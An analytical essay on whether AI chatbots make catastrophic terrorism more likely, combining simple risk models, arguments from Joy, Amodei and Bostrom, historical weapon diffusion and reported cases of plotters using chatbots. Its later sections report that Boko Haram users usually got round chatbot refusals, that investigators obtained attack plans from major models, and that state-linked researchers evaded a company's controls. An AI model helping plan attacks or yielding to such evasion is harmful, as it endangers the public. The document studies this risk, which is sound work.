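where *p* is the chance of success as the person sees it, *V* is how much they value success, and *C* is what the attempt costs them, including the risk of prison or death. If *p* is 1 per cent, only people who value success at more than 100 times the cost will try. If a tool raises *p* to 10 per cent, valuing it at more than ten times the cost is enough. More people now qualify, although nobody has become more hateful. Harm then grows for two reasons. If the tool makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed and also doubles the number of attempts, the expected number of successes rises tenfold.

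Whether people attempt an attack depends on how likely they think it is to succeed. A chatbot that made its users overconfident could therefore increase the number of attempts without making them any more likely to succeed. Observers might take the failed plots as evidence that attackers were as incompetent as ever and miss the growth in intent.

AI could also change how much people want to carry out an attack. Byman and Subrahmanian suggest that chatbots could act as mentors or confidants who validate grievances and encourage commitment. For a lone actor, such a chatbot might partly replace the small cells that Merari described. Byman and Subrahmanian caution that most socially isolated people never become terrorists and that extremist material rarely leads to violence by itself.

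Good evidence indicates that greater ability doesn't change most people's intentions. The means to kill dozens of people have long been widely available, and very few people have chosen to use them. Biologists acquire unusual abilities and almost never use them to harm the public. But a catastrophe may require only one person, so a tiny average effect could still matter. If making attacks easier led one person in a hundred million to want to carry one out, the world would have about 80 more would-be attackers.

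### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Attempts and successes need to be counted separately because the explanations make different predictions about each. After a new tool spreads, they predict roughly the following:

| Main limit on harm | Number of attempts | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, with fixed intent | Steady | Rises |
| Ability, with intent that grows alongside it | Rises | Rises |
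| Desire | Stays very low | May rise, with little effect on total harm |
| Something the tool does not supply, such as a safe haven | Steady, or rises if people overrate the tool | Steady |

Successful catastrophic attacks are so rare that a change in the success rate might go unnoticed for decades. Failed and abandoned attempts are more common, so a rise in these would probably give an earlier warning. START's data show no such rise up to the end of 2024, when there were far fewer events involving unconventional weapons than in 2000. But the data end before the most capable AI models were released, and they would not include people who kept their plans to themselves.

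The withdrawal of American forces from Afghanistan in 2021 provides a similar test of Harmouch's explanation. She reports that the UN had found up to eight new al-Qaeda training camps there by 2024, and that American intelligence could see much less than before. If outside pressure was the main limit, attempts should become more frequent. All the attacks that START recorded from 2021 to 2024 took place in Ukraine and Russia, which is mild evidence against that prediction. Harmouch could fairly reply that a weapons programme takes years and that early work leaves few traces, but then the lack of known attempts doesn't support her explanation either.

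The public totals reveal little about why people abandoned the 32 plots in START's database, and those reasons would be more informative than any of these counts. A plotter who dropped a chemical or biological plan because it was too difficult might return to it with a better tool, but one who decided that the weapon would kill the wrong people probably would not. Trial records, seized messages and interviews with former plotters could sometimes show why a plot was abandoned.

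## How cheap capability changes the link between motive and skill

Catastrophic attacks may be rare partly because the people who could carry them out are seldom the people who want to. If so, the danger depends on how much these two groups overlap as well as on their sizes. A tool that spread the necessary skill widely would increase the overlap.

### From Joy to Amodei

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave an early version of this warning in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. He expected genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to require only knowledge, without rare materials or large facilities, and so he wrote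 of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He wrote that the result would be "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

Joy was thinking partly of experts who turn to violence. He recalled a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, takes revenge by releasing a plague. He added that the world was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski was intelligent and patient and wanted to kill, and his bombs killed three people over 17 years. In Joy's view, the subject Kaczynski happened to have studied limited the harm.

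Dario Amodei quotes Joy and builds on his argument in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, though he thinks Joy was too pessimistic and rejects his proposal to give up whole areas of technology. Amodei adds that someone able to release a plague would probably have a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and so would have little reason to commit mass murder. People who do want to kill strangers often lack the discipline to learn how, so ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Amodei accepts that there are exceptions, including Kaczynski, Bruce Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo, but thinks they became famous because they were so unusual.

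Amodei argues that AI "will break the correlation" between motive and skill, because it could give a "disturbed loner" the abilities of a trained virologist without the virologist's temperament. He worries less about AI supplying isolated facts than about it guiding someone interactively over weeks or months, as technical support guides people who don't understand computers. Joy worried that knowledge would become sufficient for mass destruction, while Amodei worries that people will no longer need to acquire the knowledge themselves.

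### How many people have both

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Imagine a country with 100 million adults, of whom 1,000 would carry out a catastrophic attack if they could and 100,000 have the skill. The expected number of people with both is

*N* × *m* × *s* × *r*,

where *N* is the number of adults, *m* is the share with the motive, *s* is the share with the skill, and *r* is how likely skilled people are to have the motive compared with adults in general. Here *m* is one in 100,000 and *s* is one in 1,000. If motive and skill are unrelated, *r* is 1 and one person has both. If skilled people are ten times less likely to have the motive, *r* is 0.1 and so is the expected number. Only about one country in ten like this would contain such a person.

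Now suppose that a tool gives the skill to a random tenth of all adults, including about 100 of the 1,000 people with the motive. The number of skilled people grows a hundredfold, from 100,000 to about 10 million, but the number with both traits grows a thousandfold, from 0.1 to 100. The extra factor of ten arises because people who get the skill from the tool are as likely as any other adult to have the motive, while people who were already skilled were only a tenth as likely.

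| Motive among skilled people, compared with adults in general | People with both before the tool | People with both afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times less common | 0.1 | about 100 | 1,000-fold |
| Equally common | 1 | about 100 | 100-fold |
| Three times more common | 3 | about 100 | about 33-fold |

The correlation between motive and skill affects how many people have both before the tool is available, but it hardly affects how many have both afterward. That number depends on how many people have the motive and how many of them the tool reaches. Amodei's worry could therefore be justified even if he is wrong about the correlation. If he is right about it, the rarity of past attacks is even weaker evidence of how many people have the motive.

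### Graduates and engineers among terrorists

Many members of violent Islamist groups have been well educated, which one might not expect if skilled people seldom wanted to kill. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, listed 404 members of such groups in the Muslim world and found educational information for 284 of them. Of these, 196 (69 per cent) had at least started higher education, whereas the enrolment rate in the Arab world was about 12 per cent in the 1980s. The share would still be 48.5 per cent if none of the other 120 had done so. Among the 178 whose subject they could establish, 44 per cent had studied engineering, compared with 18 per cent of male students in the countries concerned.

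*The Madrassa Scapegoat* (Bergen and Pandey, 2006) had already described a well-educated group, the 79 people behind five major attacks. Two of them had doctorates and two more had started one (Bergen, 2015). In the four attacks with the best information, 53 per cent of the attackers had been to college, compared with 52 per cent of Americans (Bergen, 2005). Gambetta and Hertog took 75 of their 404 cases from Bergen and Pandey, so the two studies overlap.

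Amodei replies in a footnote that these findings are compatible with his argument. If an attack demands great ability, the people who succeed will be able, even if most would-be attackers are not. Suppose 1,010 people want to carry out an attack and ten of them are graduates. If each graduate has a 50 per cent chance of success and everyone else has a 0.1 per cent chance, then on average five graduates and one other person will succeed. Graduates would make up five-sixths of the successful attackers but only about 1 per cent of those who wanted to attack. If a tool then gave everyone a 50 per cent chance, about 500 non-graduates would succeed instead of one.

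This explanation fits Bergen and Pandey's sample well, because they selected major attacks that had taken place. It fits Gambetta and Hertog's less well, since people can belong to a violent group without carrying out a difficult attack. *The Quality of Terror* (Bueno De Mesquita, 2005) offers a similar explanation that applies to membership. In its mathematical model, people with low ability or little education are the most likely to volunteer, but the organisation screens them for quality. Its members can therefore be well educated even if most volunteers are not. But groups may be less selective in practice. Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, thought they took a chance on volunteers.

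A second list offers some support for the idea of screening. It covers 265 Islamist extremists who lived in Western countries and had carried out or plotted attacks there. Gambetta and Hertog could confirm higher education for only 33 of them (12.5 per cent), and small groups of plotters probably had less opportunity to choose their members than established organisations did. But Gambetta and Hertog found educational information for only 54 of the 265, and 61 per cent of those 54 had some higher education. They suspected that most of the others had not been to university, partly because the 38 whose work they could trace all had non-professional jobs.

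Screening for technical skill does not explain why there were so many engineers. In an interview with the political science website Good Authority, Gambetta and Hertog said that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to have technical roles. Only 15 per cent of the engineers whose role they could identify made bombs. Their later book, *Engineers of jihad*, also reports that engineers are absent from left-wing extremism. They attribute the pattern to thwarted ambition in countries with too few good jobs, and to a preference for order and clear answers that is more common among engineers.

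Saudi Arabia, where engineers had good job prospects, was an exception. In the combined data on Saudi militants, only two of the 20 whose subject was known had studied engineering. This supports Amodei's view that people with good prospects have too much to lose, though the sample is small. It also suggests that this restraint depends on the economy and could weaken in a country that trains more specialists than it can employ.

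The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that educated people in general are less likely to become terrorists, but it does not refute the narrower claim that people able to cause a catastrophe are less likely to. Only 23 of the 178 militants whose subject was known had studied medicine, pharmacology or science, the subjects closest to the expertise Amodei has in mind. Gambetta and Hertog also stress that militants are a minuscule share of all engineers. In the invented example, even a skilled group three times as likely as usual to have the motive would contain only three dangerous people among 100,000.

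### A chain of steps

An attack usually involves several steps, and a person may be good at some and bad at others, but the example treats skill as something people either have or lack. If all six steps of an attack must succeed and the person gets one try at each, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the six chances. The table uses invented chances and assumes that the steps are independent.

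| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all six | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% at all six | 0.07% | 0.7 |
| 50% at all six | 1.6% | 16 |
| 30% at five, 1% at one | 0.002% | 0.02 |
| 50% at five, 1% at one | 0.03% | 0.3 |
| 100% at five, 1% at one | 1% | 10 |

People who worry about AI can point to the first two rows, where a seemingly modest rise in the chance of success at each step, from 30 to 50 per cent, makes the whole attack about 21 times as likely to succeed. The effect of a measured gain therefore depends greatly on whether it applies to each step or to the whole attack. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Doubling the chance of completing the whole attack would double the risk per attempt, but doubling the chance at each of six steps would raise it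 64-fold.

Sceptics can point to the other rows. If one step still has only a 1 per cent chance of success, the whole attack cannot have a better chance than that, however good the tool is at everything else. Michael Montague estimates that the need for secrecy cuts the chance of success to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, and advice would not remove that obstacle.

However, even when one hard step keeps the final probability of success low, that probability can still grow many times over. If the hard step had a 1 per cent chance of success and the other five went from 30 per cent each to certain success, the chance of completing the attack would rise about 400-fold, to 1 per cent. A thousand attempts would then produce ten successes on average. A single hard step would keep catastrophes rare only if its chance of success were far below 1 per cent or there were few attempts.

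The simple multiplication can also underestimate the danger, because people differ in ability. Suppose half of all plotters have a 60 per cent chance at every step and the other half have no chance at any. The average at each step is still 30 per cent, but 2.3 per cent of plotters complete all six, about 32 times as many as in the first row. Nearly all the danger would come from the more capable half, so a study of average performance at each step could miss it.

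Persistence has an even larger effect. Someone who has a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt, and can try each step three times, has a 66 per cent chance of passing any given step and an 8 per cent chance of completing all six. That is about 110 times the chance of someone who tries each step only once. Extra attempts take time and money and may attract attention, so a disciplined person is more likely to make them.

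### Would the people who want to attack have the patience?

Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that the people with the most to gain from AI may not use it for such attacks. Many individual attackers are disturbed and may lack the patience for a process that could take months even with guidance. A biological attack might also be unappealing because it could infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular people, and does not fit the military fantasies that many violent people have.

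Amodei also notes that mass murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was very common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, although no new technology caused the change. This supports the objection because it suggests that people do not simply choose whichever method has become easiest. It also makes future attacks harder to predict, since one notorious attack could popularize a method that nobody currently finds attractive.

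Amodei replies that a lack of patience or interest is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none, and more selective biological attacks, which may become possible, could create new motives. He adds that ideological terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, often put much time and effort into their plans. The wish to kill as many people as possible may be extremely rare, but it only has to lead to an attack once. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over several years.

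The hijackers are weak evidence about loners, because an organisation paid for their training and sustained their commitment. A lone chatbot user might have neither kind of support. But some lone attackers are patient. The ones Pollard described had prepared for weeks or months before they attacked on impulse.

The objection succeeds only if nearly all would-be attackers lack the patience to use the tool. In the invented country, the tool gave the skill to about 100 people with the motive. If one in 20 of them had the patience to use it, there would be five dangerous people, 50 times the original 0.1. If only one in 1,000 did, the tool would add 0.1 dangerous people, which would only double the original number.

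Better AI could also reduce how much patience an attacker needs. The "powerful AI" that Amodei describes would work on tasks by itself for days or weeks and direct equipment or other people. If its safeguards failed to stop it from helping, an impatient person would find it easier to use than a chatbot that left them to do all the work.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, makes the same concern more general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals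 from causing mass harm and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

One kind of black ball would make mass destruction too easy, as in Bostrom's imagined world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common objects. He argues that any large population includes an "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. If the technology empowers enough of these people, devastation follows. This is the same overlap between motive and ability as in the invented country, applied to the whole world.

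The more damage one attack can do, the fewer capable people it takes to cause a disaster, so a destructive technology can be catastrophic even if not everyone can use it. Bostrom considers a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If it were a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a disease that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

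Bostrom therefore doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. One would be enough if each could kill everybody, but it would take more than a thousand if each could kill only a million people. He treats each order of magnitude in this range as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range three orders wide and 5 per cent of one six orders wide.

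The same reasoning shows why a rapid spread of skill would be dangerous. A hundredfold increase in the overlap is two orders of magnitude, which covers between a third and two-thirds of the same range. But these calculations apply to the devastation of civilisation. For attacks that one person could carry out and that would kill thousands, halving the number of people with the motive should roughly halve the number of attacks. Reducing motive is therefore more useful against smaller catastrophes than Bostrom's estimate suggests.

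Bostrom also identifies a period when motive could be easier to manage. A dangerous technology may at first require specialised equipment and training, so only people in certain laboratories can use it. Screening those people more closely could reduce the risk considerably and allow time for other defences. AI that taught outsiders the skill would shorten this period, though it would not supply the equipment.

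Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says technology is extremely unlikely ever to make such destruction near-inevitable. Nielsen points out that the answer depends on more than the laws of nature, since the danger of a disease, for example, depends on people's existing immunity. Expert intuition may also be a poor guide. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War, claimed to speak as an expert in explosives when he said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

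The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018), he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that individuals and small groups were becoming more destructive. He also warned against basing policy on extreme and unlikely scenarios, and thought governments had responded badly to such scenarios about nanotechnology. These forecasts can be far off. In his essay, Joy wrote that the breakthrough needed for "assemblers", machines that would build things molecule by molecule, was likely within 20 years, but nobody had built one by 2020.

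The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom Hanson quotes, goes further. In The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain* (2012), he proposes that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He asked weapons experts and found no weapon that would let one person kill more than hundreds. Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb, which killed 168 people, is consistent with this, and even the 9/11 attacks killed only about 150 people per hijacker. Kelly argues that this is because more powerful technologies take more people to build and operate, and those people resist using them to kill.

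Kelly admits that his research was not thorough, and the average number of deaths per participant is weak evidence of the most that one person could cause. His explanation is still a serious challenge to Joy, because computers and the internet had spread much knowledge by 2012 without producing the lone mass killers Joy feared. The explanation is less reassuring about AI, because a chatbot can replace some collaborators, and one without safeguards would not refuse to help. It also applies better to bombs and guns than to a contagious disease, which can spread without further help from the attacker.

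## What attackers did when tools became cheap, from dynamite to chatbots

Several means of violence have become cheap and easy to use over the past 160 years, so history can be used as a rough test of the incompetence argument. If a lack of skill keeps attackers from killing many people, inept attackers should have killed more people each time this happened. The test is rough because nobody systematically counted failed attacks for most of that period, so historians can compare death tolls more easily than success rates.

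### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. Earlier high explosives were so unstable that they often killed the people who handled them. Miners and builders could use dynamite with little training, and industry made it in huge quantities. Revolutionaries soon began using it too.

The People's Will, a Russian revolutionary group, set off dynamite in the Winter Palace in February 1880. The explosion killed 11 people but missed Tsar Alexander II, whom the group killed with a bomb in March 1881 after several failed attempts. From 1881 to 1885, Irish republicans based in America bombed British cities. They hit the Tower of London, the House of Commons and the London Underground, but killed very few people. Three of the bombers died in December 1884 when their own device went off under London Bridge.

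Many of the anarchists who used dynamite and other new explosives in the 1890s fit Schneier's description of the modern terrorist as an idiot. In December 1893 Auguste Vaillant threw a bomb into the French Chamber of Deputies but killed nobody. Two months later Martial Bourdin died near the Royal Observatory in Greenwich when the bomb he was carrying exploded.

Much deadlier attacks came later. In September 1920 a bomb in a horse-drawn wagon killed 38 people on Wall Street, and the police never established who left it. In May 1927 Andrew Kehoe, a farmer and school board treasurer in Bath, Michigan, killed 44 people, 38 of them children, mostly by blowing up the local school. Kehoe acted alone, 60 years after Nobel patented dynamite. He had experience with explosives because he used them on his farm, as many farmers then did.

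Dynamite made it possible for one person to kill dozens, but only after a long time, and a few capable people carried out the worst attacks. The typical bomber remained clumsy. Someone who accurately described the incompetent bombers of 1895 would still have underestimated the attacks that followed.

Two other changes make the effect of dynamite hard to isolate. Governments restricted explosives (Britain passed a new law in 1883, during the Irish campaign), which probably kept the death toll down. Steam-powered presses and the telegraph also spread news faster in those decades, so a small bomb could frighten a whole country. Some of the enthusiasm for bombing may have come more from the publicity than from dynamite's killing power.

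### Guns and vehicles

A few attackers have used two kinds of weapon on the same day, so the weapons can be compared with the same person and motive. Anders Breivik spent months preparing the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. He then went to the island of Utøya with guns, and 69 people died there. On 1 January 2025 a supporter of the Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. Two bombs he had left nearby did not explode. In both cases the attacker did far more harm with something he had bought or rented than with something he had made, though two cases prove little and the targets differed as well as the weapons.

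Bergen compared the sender of the anthrax letters, which killed five people, with Omar Mateen, who shot dead 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in June 2016. No terrorist group had trained Mateen, but he worked as a security guard and knew how to handle a gun.

Attacking people with a gun or a truck takes little skill because the manufacturer has already designed, built and tested it. The attacker only has to aim or drive, which millions of people can do, so even an inept attacker can be very dangerous. This is a serious problem for the incompetence argument as a general claim about violence. It is less of a problem for the argument about catastrophes, because nobody sells a finished weapon that would let a private buyer kill thousands.

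Vehicles also show that a means of attack can be widely available for decades before many attackers use it. Cars and trucks were common in rich countries for most of the twentieth century, but ramming attacks were rare. In 2014 the Islamic State's spokesman urged supporters in the West to attack with whatever they had, cars included. In July 2016 a man with a rented truck killed 86 people in Nice. In 2017 an Islamic State supporter killed eight people with a truck in Manhattan, and a right-wing extremist drove into protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia, killing a woman.

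The idea of using trucks as weapons had spread, along with a few notorious examples to copy, though trucks were no easier to drive than before. This fits the view that desire and fashion limit many attacks more than ability does. It also means that a few years without attacks after a tool such as a chatbot becomes available are weak evidence that attackers will keep ignoring it.

### Commercial drones

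Small drones became cheap consumer goods in the early 2010s. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes the Islamic State as an early adopter, and by 2017 the group was using modified drones against Iraqi and American forces. CSIS reports that Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, has made drones part of its wider military campaigns. In 2023 Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan, used a drone to drop a member into Punjab. Acts Social's *Digital Shadows* describes how an offshoot of Boko Haram, which had previously used drones only to watch its enemies, tried to attack a military base in north-eastern Nigeria with four drones carrying grenades.

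All four groups are organised, and most had territory or a safe haven where they could practise. Less established attackers did worse. In August 2018 somebody flew two drones carrying explosives towards a parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. The explosions injured seven soldiers and killed nobody.

Drones thus helped competent groups more than inept individuals. Anybody could buy one, but turning a consumer drone into a weapon takes skill. Chatbots resemble drones more than guns in this respect, because an attacker may get much of the necessary knowledge from them but still has to do the rest.

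### Why some tools spread and others do not

The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin has tried to explain which technologies violent groups adopt with her theory of "lethal empowerment", which Broekaret and Clarke summarise in an article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. In full, the theory lists ten traits that such technologies tend to share: they are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to transport, easy to conceal, effective, useful for several purposes, mature, sold commercially and easy to customise. They also tend to belong to a cluster of new technologies that reinforce one another, as dynamite did with the telegraph and the popular press. The New Orleans attacker combined new and old technologies in this way, scouting the area with smart glasses and then using a truck.

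The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman had drawn up a similar list in 2007, of nine traits that make a weapon attractive to terrorists, with initials that spell MURDEROUS. Most overlap with Cronin's, but "enjoyable" does not. That trait fits Amodei's remark that a biological attack has little appeal for people with military fantasies.

Nobody has tested either list empirically. Their makers drew them up after seeing which tools terrorists had used, so both lists are likely to fit past cases. A fairer test would score new technologies in advance and then check which ones attackers took up. Even so, the lists separate the cases in this section quite well. A truck has nearly all of Cronin's traits, while a biological weapon has few of them, which helps explain why so few groups followed Aum Shinrikyo.

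Some terrorism researchers approach the same question through affordances, the psychologist James J. Gibson's word for what an environment allows an animal or a person to do. A tree can be a refuge, a source of food or a lookout, depending on who is using it. Similarly, what a tool offers an attacker depends on the attacker's needs and skills as well as on the tool, and may have little to do with what its designers intended. This raises the questions of what the tool can do for an attacker, how easily the attacker can get and use it, and what it achieves in the world or in people's minds.

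Chatbots are free or cheap, and anybody who can type can use one. Access is still uneven, since only 13 per cent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 per cent in Mozambique were online in 2025, and both countries face severe terrorist violence. Chatbots clearly make research, translation and propaganda faster, but attackers could already do much of this with a search engine. It is hardest to tell whether chatbots make attackers more effective, because more propaganda does not necessarily bring in more recruits, nor does a better-researched plan necessarily kill more people.

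Attackers can also be misled by what researchers call a false affordance, a use that a tool appears to have but does not. Biological weapons were one for Aum, which spent years on them but, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody with them. A chatbot that gives confident but mistaken advice would be another, and it could even make the public safer for a while by drawing plotters away from methods that work.

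History partly supports the expectation that terrorist groups will adopt proven tools and seldom invent their own. CSIS points out that even the 9/11 attacks combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism. The Islamic State's great technical success was using social media platforms others had built more aggressively than most governments did. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with low-level attackers becoming modestly more competent.

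Some earlier alarms about new technology proved premature. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that terrorists might attack with a few keystrokes instead of suicide vests. By mid-2026 nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, although computers had met most of the conditions on Cronin's list for years.

But the pattern of adoption is less reassuring about AI than about, say, engineered viruses, because a chatbot is the kind of finished, commercial product that terrorists do adopt. It is unclear whether a good chatbot would lead them to try unfamiliar weapons or only make them better with guns and bombs, though most of the evidence so far points to the latter.

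### Chatbots in known plots

Investigators can often tell that a plotter used a chatbot, because the conversations are on a phone or a company's servers. They have much more trouble telling whether the chatbot made the plotter more capable, because nobody can observe what that person would have done without it.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague looked for plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI had played an operational role, excluding the much more common use of AI for propaganda. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) counts "at least eleven" since the beginning of 2025 and analyses twelve. It opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI.

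A dozen cases is not many. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), the European police agency's annual report on terrorism, records 45 attacks and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences in the European Union in 2025. World Border Security Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators* counts 22 of those attacks as completed and 20 as foiled. ICCT's twelve plots would equal only about a quarter of the 45 attacks even if all had taken place in the EU in 2025, and they actually cover two continents and a longer period. Some uses of AI will have escaped notice, so the true share could be higher.

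The number of plots involving chatbots will almost certainly rise, because once nearly everybody uses chatbots, nearly every plotter will too, just as nearly every plotter now has a phone. The rise alone will therefore be little evidence that chatbots help attackers. It would be more informative to compare how often plotters who relied on AI completed their attacks, and how many people they killed, with the results of similar plotters who did not. Nobody can do this reliably with a dozen cases and no matched comparison group.

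Two attacks in the United States in 2025 show why individual cases are hard to interpret. On 1 January, an American special forces soldier blew up a rented Tesla truck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. He shot himself, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. In May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in California, killing only himself. Federal investigators said he had also consulted an AI chat program. The soldier had years of military training and might well have managed without a chatbot. The clinic bomber may have gained more, but nobody can tell from the outcome whether the advice made him more dangerous.

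The bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025 was deadlier. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reported that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. The Indian investigators' charge sheet, which CSIS cites from press reports, alleges that the main accused consulted both YouTube and ChatGPT about making a rocket, but it was an exploding car that killed people. If he could get the same information from a YouTube video, he gained little from ChatGPT.

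The case does show that a person in a real and lethal conspiracy asked a chatbot for technical help, so terrorists don't use AI only for propaganda. How much the chatbot helped is unknown.

### An insurgency with AI units

The most detailed account of terrorists using AI comes from north-eastern Nigeria. In the summer of 2025 and early 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that members had begun using AI years before the interviews.

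Her July 2026 study draws on 57 face-to-face conversations with the 27. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises it at length. Former members named six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and said that both of Boko Haram's main factions had used them to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, design explosive devices, plan attacks and afterwards review what had gone wrong.

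Both factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line, with laptops and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed their questions to commanders or to the unit, which consulted the chatbots and sent back answers. Foreign jihadists, some with links to the Islamic State, had come to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters reportedly attended one session.

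So even a tool designed for untrained users spread partly through in-person teaching. Boko Haram learned to use chatbots in camps, from people with more experience, much as earlier militants had learned to use weapons. A lone actor has no such teachers. The insurgents also had territory, money, weapons and years of combat experience, which chatbots don't supply.

Former members said that their bombs had become more powerful. One recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters were killed, and said that AI had since helped the group to see that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. This was advice on organisation, which militant groups are often bad at, rather than technical instruction.

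The study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former members' recollections could not establish either. Insurgents who survive years of fighting learn from experience, and foreign trainers may have brought other skills along with the laptops. Members were also enthusiastic about AI and may have credited it with improvements that had other causes. One former commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI." A better test would compare the lethality of the group's attacks before and after the units appeared, ideally against similar groups without them.

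The former members reported gains only in conventional warfare. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich's conclusion that the group's use of AI "remains conventional". It also reports that some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, which Juelich treats as a warning. If these accounts are right, the group had some interest in such weapons and access to good advice, but still kept to guns and explosives. Perhaps it needed nothing else, its members judged the task too hard, or the chatbots refused to help.

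Refusals seem the least likely explanation, since trained users told Juelich that they could usually get round them. Juelich also notes that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, an American federal watchdog, reported that its investigators had obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies to counter extremist material, found that a third of 27 models gave helpful answers to terrorism-related requests, according to ICCT. In results it shared in October, three in five models failed its safety test, CBS News reported in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

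*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) accepts that AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier to catastrophic terrorism, but says that successful attacks also depend on whether the material and organisational barriers prove as easy to overcome. Its more distinctive point is that wars such as Nigeria's produce radicalised people with operational experience, who are the most likely to get past those remaining barriers. The incompetence argument relies on plotters being inept, which these people are not.

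### What an AI company found on its own service

AI companies can see what people ask before they act, which police and researchers usually cannot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers misuse of Claude models that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The company chose these cases as notable examples, so they are not typical of what its users do.

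Three of the five cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. The company was worried because the research had both peaceful and dangerous uses, several projects had links to state programmes, and the users had hidden where they were or what they were doing. It treats the cases as evidence that researchers with links to states keep getting round its controls to use its models, not as a sign that Claude is about to enable a biological attack.

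The help varied a great deal. In one case a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the company's filters confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another, a user had a much stronger model draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. A trained scientist could have written the application without AI, so the model probably mainly saved time.

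The five cases include no inept attackers, so they provide no evidence about them. Perhaps few beginners ask for such help, or perhaps Anthropic's filters, designed mainly to keep beginners from known biological weapons, stop them before there is much to report. Anthropic also remarks that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. Careless plotters who once confided in informants may now confide in chatbots, which would make them easier to catch as long as the company is monitoring chats.

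A case involving conventional weapons comes closer to showing an effect. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers while developing a guided rocket. Its members already had the hardware and some expertise, and they ran several copies of the model at once, giving each a different job. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The group test-fired a rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon.

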